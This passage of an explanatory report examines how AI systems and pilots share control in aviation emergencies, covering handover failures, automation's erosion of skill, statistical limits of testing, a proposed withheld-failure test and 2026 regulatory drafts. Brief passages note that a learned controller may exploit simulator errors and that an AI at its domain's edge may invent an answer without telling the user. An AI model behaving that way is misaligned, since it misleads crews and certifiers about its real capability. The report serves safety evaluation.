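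This kind of failure had happened before, and there was a procedure for unreliable speed. Pilots usually get through it by holding a pitch angle and engine power known to be safe. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* states that neither copilot had training in flying with doubtful speeds, but BEA lists a simulator exercise on this for all three pilots in the 2008–09 training season. None of them connected the lost speed readings with the procedure.

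The disconnection was correct as detection, because the speeds were unreliable. The problem was the handover, which suddenly gave two surprised pilots the whole job of flying, at high altitude, in the dark and in turbulence, with less protection against a stall than they were used to. They also had to work out the cause from a list of messages, which the other copilot read out in a disorganised way.

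Even the stall warning became misleading. It stopped after 54 seconds, although the stall had become worse. This happened because the measured speeds had fallen so low that the computers treated them as invalid. When the pilot flying later correctly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning restarted. A monitor that goes silent because its data are unusable should display that fact, or crews will take the silence as good news.

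The pilots did not hand over control clearly to each other either. At one point the left-seat copilot took control, and the other copilot took it back almost immediately without saying so.

### Calling back a resting pilot

Randall Bailey and his colleagues at NASA studied a different handover, in which one pilot has to bring another up to date. *Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) describes the experiment, which NASA ran with the FAA. Thirty-six airline pilots, in 18 crews, flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator from Denver to Albuquerque. Some flew as a normal pair and some alone. In the third arrangement, one pilot could call for help from the other, who "rested" while wearing a device that blocked out the sights and sounds of the cockpit.

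All the crews landed safely in every failure scenario, but both single pilots and pairs made errors. Single pilots also dropped tasks, and they generally rated the safety of flying alone during a failure as completely unacceptable.

In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety During an In-Flight Airspeed Failure*, Etherington, Collins and colleagues (2017) reported on a problem resembling the start of the Air France 447 accident. A light warned that the speed displays disagreed, and louder warnings came later. According to Sarter and colleagues, 67% of the two-pilot crews noticed the light before the louder warnings, compared with 56% of crews with a resting pilot and 33% of single pilots.

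The rates fall in the expected order, but the samples were probably small. The smallest group that can produce 56% is nine. If there were nine runs of each kind, six pairs and three single pilots noticed the light, and a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about a third of the time. The 67% is more useful to a designer because it means a third of full crews also missed the light.

*Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*, by Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, examines runs in which a shaft broke on one of the two main generators. The failure set off many warnings at once, and the crew had to pick the checklist for the shaft from several that seemed to apply. There were six runs of each kind.

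| | Two pilots | One resting | One pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right checklist first | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Ran the right checklist before landing | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Average time to start a checklist | About 100 seconds | 241 seconds | About 100 seconds |

The resting pilot could return only after two minutes, and all but one of those crews waited for that before starting a checklist. Kramer and colleagues attributed the remaining delay of about 20 seconds to briefing the returning pilot. But one crew took 516 seconds, and without it the average falls to 186 seconds and the remaining delay disappears. So we can't tell from these figures how long a briefing takes. The resting pilots had also been awake, and a pilot woken from sleep would presumably need longer.

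Omissions from the briefing may matter more than its length. In one run that Sarter and colleagues describe, the pilot flying did not say which checklist items were done, and the returning pilot wrongly assumed that the remaining items had been completed.

The automation caused a similar gap in the pilots' knowledge. With one generator lost, the 737 kept switching off equipment to save electricity without alerting the pilots, which could shut down the units that supply air to the cabin. Seven of the 18 runs ended in a loss of cabin pressure, including two with a full crew. The pilots put on oxygen masks in only two of those seven runs.

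### Making the handover easier

The most direct remedy is to hand over less control at once. Flying's *In Search of Lost Airspeed* argues that when the autopilot on Air France 447 lost its speed data, it should have gone into a "coast mode" that kept the aircraft steady. That seems right for this flight. The aircraft had been flying steadily, the speed readings agreed again after about a minute, and holding the nose near 2.5 degrees with the same thrust would probably have been enough until then.

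Coasting could be dangerous in other cases. If an engine were losing power while the speed readings were wrong, holding the nose up would slow the aircraft towards a stall. A coast mode would therefore need a time limit and a check on a measurement other than speed, such as angle of attack. Only argument supports a coast mode so far, although Sinha's drone does something similar when it keeps its options available until the slower model responds.

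A second remedy is to show the crew what the automation has lost and what still works. Etherington, Kramer and Young propose a cockpit page that traces flight data from the sensors to the automatic functions that use them. On Air France 447, such a page might have shown that the autopilot and the stall protection both depended on airspeed readings that no longer agreed. For damage like United 232's, the page would also have to show which controls still had any effect, which requires measuring the aircraft's response. NASA tested system diagrams together with electronic checklists on 12 airline crews in a simulator, and the crews responded to failures significantly better. Because the crews had both aids, the result does not show how much the diagrams contributed.

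Displays can also show pilots what to do. Sarter and colleagues cite experiments in which displays that combined commands with the aircraft's status led to fewer wrong first reactions and faster recoveries. Such commands save time only if the data behind them are reliable, which is often uncertain during a handover.

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested a way to involve pilots earlier. They gave 32 professional pilots a series of emergencies that required diverting to another airport. One version of their software stayed in the background until the emergency, then recommended up to three airports. Another gave small hints throughout the flight about problems at nearby airports, such as bad weather, and left the choice to the pilot. A third combined the two, and in a fourth condition the pilots had no AI.

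The continuous hints helped pilots think beyond what the software covered, and pilots accepted this version better. Hints and recommendations together led to faster decisions. Zhang and colleagues think a bare recommendation makes people reason backwards from the answer, whereas hints let them start from the situation. Hints also leave less to explain at handover, since the pilot has already been following the options. However, pilots in the test only had to choose an airport, not find out what a damaged aircraft could still do.

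Training is the remaining remedy. All three pilots of Air France 447 had practised handling unreliable speed readings, so practising a failure once is not enough for a crew to recognise it later. Casner's less predictable drills are one answer. Landman and colleagues instead taught pilots a routine for the first moments of an emergency, "calm down, observe, outline, lead". According to Sarter and colleagues, the routine improved decisions in simulated problems such as cargo sliding towards the tail, but some pilots found it too complicated to use while startled.

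In a simpler routine for dividing the work, the captain first announces, "I have the aircraft and radios. You have got everything else." Once the aircraft is stable, the captain describes the situation and then asks what the other pilot is finding. An AI handing over control could similarly report what it is still controlling, its best estimate of what has happened and which readings may be wrong.

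### Whether automation erodes the skill it depends on

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can erode the skills operators need when it fails. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator's remaining job is to watch a system that nearly always works and take over when it doesn't. But skills fade without practice, and a takeover is likely to happen in unusual conditions that require more skill than normal. Operators get less practice as automation becomes more reliable, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

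The record of the pilot flying Air France 447 gives an idea of the scale. In the previous six months he had flown 368 hours, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. If he flew by hand for five minutes around each of them, which is only a guess, that comes to:

34 × 5 = 170 minutes, or less than 1% of his flying time

Hardly any of the pilot's hand flying would have been at 35,000 feet, where the autopilot disconnected. Studies of airline pilots suggest that hand flying depends more on recent practice than on total experience, so a long career does little to keep the skill from fading.

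Skills other than steering are also at risk. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, designed an experiment around the A330's fuel system, which normally runs almost entirely by itself. The crews in the experiment had to take over the system while faults in the automation hid a more serious problem. The crew of Air Transat 236, also an A330, fed fuel into a leak.

One reply to Bainbridge is that automation has made flying safer overall, even if it has cost pilots some skill. Both can be true. Suppose that, without a certain automatic system, crews would crash once in a million flights. The system prevents all those crashes, but it hands back control once in 100,000 flights, and crews who are out of practice crash in 5% of those cases:

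1/100,000 × 0.05 = 0.5 crashes per million flights

The system has halved the number of crashes. If regular practice cut the 5% to 1%, the rate would fall to 0.1 per million, so the lost skill would still account for most of the remaining crashes.

Simulator practice can maintain pilots' skills for known tasks, and airlines can check whether it is working. One study described by the Flight Safety Foundation used "first look" data, which record how a pilot flies a manoeuvre without a briefing. The pilots flew basic manoeuvres, including an engine failure on take-off, without automatic thrust or the usual guidance displays. But Bainbridge argued that nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of, so training has to teach general strategies as well as particular responses.

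The most ambitious response is to automate the takeover too, so that no out-of-practice human has to do it. This can work very well for foreseen failures, as it did with NASA's thrust controller. For unforeseen failures, Bainbridge's problem gets worse, because the crew would have even less reason to practise and would face only the failures that neither layer of automation could handle. An AI that could improvise would avoid this problem, but that ability would have to be demonstrated first.

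## Testing the arrangement before it carries passengers

The simplest demonstration would be to fly the system for a long time and count the crashes, but the number of hours makes this hopeless. If catastrophes happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is exp(−λT). To say with 95% confidence that λ is below one in a billion, testers need enough clean hours to bring that chance down to 5%:

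T = ln 20 ÷ 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to complete the required 3 billion hours. A single crash in that time would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours.

Simulators are much faster. At the speed of MAVEN's drone simulator, one computer could run three billion hours in about 15 years, and a hundred computers could do it in two months. But those hours could replace real ones only if the simulator produced the same failures that occur in the real world, and just as often. Even a perfect result would apply only to the failures that engineers had put into the simulator.

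It helps to split the rate in two. The rate of crashes from unprecedented failures is the rate at which such failures occur, multiplied by the chance that the crew and the AI then lose the aircraft. Suppose one occurs every 10 million hours. An arrangement that lost one aircraft in 100 would then meet the usual limit:

10⁻⁷ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁹ per hour

Testing can't measure how often unprecedented failures occur, but it can help estimate the chance of losing the aircraft when one does, because testers can cause strange failures on purpose. Pilots did poorly enough in the United 232 simulator trials that a limit of one loss per 100 such failures may be too strict, so the standard remains how well ordinary crews do.

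### Failures the developers have never seen

A usable test could go like this:

1. People who did not build the system invent the failures. Accident investigators, mechanics and test pilots from other companies would be good choices.
2. They lodge the list with the regulator, and the developers freeze their software before seeing any of it.
3. A referee compares each failure with the faults used in training and removes any that belong to the same failure family.
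4. Testers run every remaining failure on the AI alone, on a crew alone and on the two together. The crews are a random sample of working pilots who do not know what is coming.
5. They repeat each run to see whether the result is consistent.
6. They score lives saved and options kept, as well as whether the aircraft landed.

One invented failure might be a cargo door that tears off and wedges against the tail, so that the elevators can raise the nose but not lower it. Debris also blocks one of the tubes that measure airspeed. If the engines are mounted under the wings, a pilot could still lower the nose by reducing thrust. The test should also include some flights with no faults and some familiar faults with an unusual first symptom, because an AI that invents a remedy when a checklist would do is dangerous too, as the pilots' improvised computer reset on AirAsia 8501 showed.

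Repetition is cheap for software, and a controller could easily fly each failure a hundred times. A crew can meet a failure by surprise only once, so every repeat needs new pilots. With 20 failures, three crews for each and two arrangements that include a crew, the testers need 120 flights. If each crew flies two of them, that takes 60 crews, half as many again as in Gillen's study of 40. Sixty flights per arrangement is just about enough to detect an improvement from 50% to 75%:

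(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.25² ≈ 55 flights

Testing the AI alone, the crew alone, and the two together shows whether the division of authority itself causes deaths. Suppose the AI alone saves the aircraft in 12 of the 20 failures and crews alone save it in 10, with six in common. At least one of them can then handle 16 of the failures. If the two together save only 11, they do worse than the AI alone, probably because of the handover or the rule about whose command counts. Testing only the AI would not reveal this problem.

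Testers can use a simulator to score options, which is harder than counting landings. They save its state just before and just after any action that cannot be undone, such as shutting down an engine. From each saved state, a reference program given the exact faults flies 100 continuations. If 80 end well from the earlier state and only 30 from the later one, the action was bad, even if that flight landed safely. This lets testers separate sound improvisation from luck, which accident investigators can rarely do.

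### What twenty successes prove

Suppose the AI, or the AI and crew together, saves the aircraft in all 20 withheld failures. If the true chance of losing the aircraft is p for each new type of failure, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting that to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

So a perfect score is compatible with losing about one aircraft in seven. More failures narrow the range, though slowly:

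| Types of failure tested | Types on which the aircraft was lost | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 20 | 1 | 22% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

Flying each of the 20 failures a hundred times does not help here, because the test still covers only 20 types. Treating the 2,000 runs as independent would put the limit at 0.15%. But if a controller always crashed on one type in ten, there would be a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that the test included none of those types, and the controller would then pass all 2,000 runs.

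The calculation also assumes that the invented failures are a fair sample of the ones that will happen, and there is no way to draw such a sample. The controller can look worse than it would be in service if the inventors know its weak points, or better if they have little imagination. It would make sense for testers to use two lists, one drawn at random from a long catalogue to estimate a success rate, and the other filled with the hardest cases anyone can devise to find faults.

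Language models could write thousands of failure scenarios for testing, but if a language model is also on board, the two may share blind spots, as the models in *AeroCopilotBench* did.

Regulators could partly check the inventors by keeping their old lists of failures and comparing them with the strange failures that airlines report over the next five years. If the two look nothing alike, the test was a poor guide and its success rate means little. The results would come late, but they would improve the next test.

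### When the simulator is wrong about the damage

An airliner simulator calculates forces from tables of wind-tunnel and flight-test data, nearly all of it from intact aircraft. If part of a wing is torn away, the simulator has to extrapolate, so it is least reliable in the cases the test is about. An invented failure, unlike United 232, also has no flight recording to check the simulation against.

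A learned controller makes the problem worse, because training rewards whatever works in the simulator, including anything that works only because of an error in it. There are a few ways to catch this:

- **Vary the uncertain numbers.** If a controller lands 95% of the time with the simulator's best estimate of the damage, and 40% of the time when testers change that estimate by a fifth, the 95% mostly reflects the estimate.
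- **Use another simulator**, built by a different team from different data. Where the two disagree about whether the aircraft survives, neither result should count as a success.
- **Record where each flight went.** Testers should count separately any landing that passed through speeds and angles for which nobody has measured the forces.

A scale model can supply some of the missing measurements, and engineers can really tear its tail off. For a model to move like the full-size aircraft under the same gravity, its speed and the duration of its motions have to shrink with the square root of its length, and its weight with the cube. At one-sixteenth of full size, flying in air of the same density:

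| | Full-size aircraft | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Approach speed | 215 knots | 54 knots |
| One phugoid cycle | 50 seconds | 12.5 seconds |
| Weight | 160 tonnes | 39 kilograms |

Everything happens four times as fast on the model, so its engines must also respond four times as fast, or a test of thrust steering would be too hard. NASA has flown a jet-powered airliner model of about this size, 5.5% of full scale, to study loss of control. But the air's viscosity affects a small, slow wing far more than a full-size one. The Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in the airflow, is 64 times lower for this model, so the air may separate differently from a stalled wing or a torn edge.

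Full-size flight tests avoid that problem but allow only faults that the crew can reverse, such as a frozen control surface or hydraulic pumps switched off. There are too few of these tests to give a success rate. They are mainly useful for checking the simulator, provided engineers write down its predictions before the flight. A surprise like the MD-11's speed without hydraulics should make engineers doubt even thousands of simulated landings if they depended on the same prediction.

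### What regulators ask for in late 2026

No regulator appears to require a withheld-failure test. The rules for AI in aircraft are still drafts, and they mostly cover how to show that a system works within stated conditions.

EASA has gone furthest. In its March 2024 concept paper, it asks the developer to define an *operational domain*, the conditions under which the whole system is designed to work, and a more detailed *operational design domain* (ODD) for the learned part. The developer must gain confidence that the trained model copes with unseen data and is robust "in all foreseeable conditions", which more or less by definition exclude an unprecedented failure.

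Even conditions inside the domain are hard to cover. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, write that EASA's guidelines require proof that the domain has no critical gaps. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into evidence about its learned part.

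How the developer describes the domain greatly affects how well it accounts for damage to the aircraft. Designers of self-driving cars usually list scenarios. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) instead defines the domain of an aircraft's learned component through its data. That could allow for failures with unforeseen causes, if their effects stay within the declared ranges. But a domain made only of ranges could miss an elevator frozen in smooth cruise, as a runtime monitor can, so it would also have to describe how the readings respond to a command.

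EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. The public comment period closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to each part of aviation. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it would at first limit how critical an AI system's job may be, and that it would not allow learning during operation. It also said that the proposals address how a system behaves when it receives data from outside its intended domain.

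EASA's approach outside the domain relies on monitoring and on a person who can step in. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warns in the same article that an AI system at the edge of its domain may stop giving answers, or make one up without telling the user. Engineers have begun testing monitors for this in flight. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* shows an aircraft breaking off a landing at an air-taxi site because puppets representing people were on the ground. Breaking off was a safe response there, but a badly damaged aircraft may not have one.

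In June 2026, EASA proposed a third issue of the concept paper, with guidance on advanced automation that goes beyond human oversight and also covers reinforcement learning. EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) suggested asking whether the validation evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions", and whether the human's expected role is realistic when things go wrong. A withheld-failure test would be one way to answer these questions.

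In the US, the FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates *learned* AI, which is fixed before it flies, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in service and remains a research topic. The developer of a learned system has to consider the full range of conditions it will meet in service. If conditions later fall outside that range, the FAA would respond through its ordinary programme for monitoring aircraft in service. This is reasonable for gradual changes, such as new routes or ageing sensors, but it would correct for an unprecedented failure only after the accident.

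The FAA warns in its roadmap that an AI system's anomalous behaviour may not be "identified, or even identifiable" in the usual failure analysis. The agency wants companies to start with low-risk uses, one project at a time, and in 2024 it thought that agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project that ended in September 2024, also concluded that assurance and certification needed significant advances first.

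Manufacturers will probably rely most on a joint standard from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation electronics. According to the committee's slides on the draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only systems that are trained by supervised learning, meaning on examples paired with correct answers, and that do not change in service. It does not cover systems above assurance level C, which corresponds to failures graded "major". The draft drew about 1,800 comments in its first ballot, and its target date slipped from June to 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*.

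The draft deals with the unknown mainly through these limits. It keeps learned software out of jobs where a surprise could be fatal, and relies on the surrounding system to contain other surprises. Flying a crippled airliner is well above level C. A controller meant only for aircraft that would otherwise be lost could still switch on by mistake in a healthy one, as MCAS did. The safety assessment has to grade that risk too, although a manufacturer might object that the controller can do little harm by failing when the aircraft is already doomed. The first issue also leaves out human factors, so it would not settle whether a handover works.

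Applied to the kinds of system discussed earlier, the three approaches come out like this:

| System | EASA's 2025 proposal | Draft joint standard, first issue | FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on labelled examples, then fixed | Covered, with limited criticality | Covered up to level C | Project by project |
| Controller trained by reinforcement learning, then fixed | Later | Second issue | Project by project |
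| Language model | Later | Outside its scope | Project by project |
| Controller that learns during the flight | Not allowed | Excluded | Research topic |

The EASA entries for reinforcement learning and language models are based on Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, which lists reinforcement learning and generative AI as topics for later. EUROCAE expects to finish a study in June 2027 of what the joint standard lacks for reinforcement learning. The table omits NASA's thrust controller for the MD-11 because engineers wrote its rules, so ordinary software standards apply. That is an advantage over a learned controller when the failure has already been identified.

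### Questions to ask before accepting it

Whoever signs off the arrangement could ask the manufacturer:

1. Who invented the test failures, and had the developers seen any of them, or earlier ones by the same people?
2. How many types of failure were there, as distinct from runs, and what failure rate does the result still allow?
3. How did ordinary crews do on the same failures, without warning?
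4. Did the crew and the AI together do at least as well as the better of the two alone?
5. When the AI failed, did anything alert the crew, and how much time did they have left?
6. How wrong can the simulator's estimate of the damage be before the landings turn into crashes?
7. Which of the AI's commands still reach the controls once the aircraft has left the stated domain?
8. If there is a simpler backup that is guaranteed to be safe, why is it not in charge all the time? The FAA's roadmap raises this question about runtime monitors. A good answer would be that the backup can keep the aircraft level but cannot land it.
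9. Which software changes cancel the result? The FAA expects a new safety case for each retrained version, and a retrained version should also face new failures, since the old ones may now be in its training data.

A very high score should prompt a closer look at the test. These are signs that it was too easy:

- Ordinary crews passed nearly everything too, so the failures were probably not strange enough.
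- Scores rose with every round while the same people wrote the failures. The developers may have learned the inventors' habits.
- A language model named the real accident on which a failure was based.
- The AI landed safely every time but gave a different diagnosis on each run, which suggests that the diagnosis had little to do with the landing.
- The manufacturer reports only an average, which could hide one type of failure in 20 that kills everyone on board every time.
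- The pilots in the joint runs had helped to develop the system.
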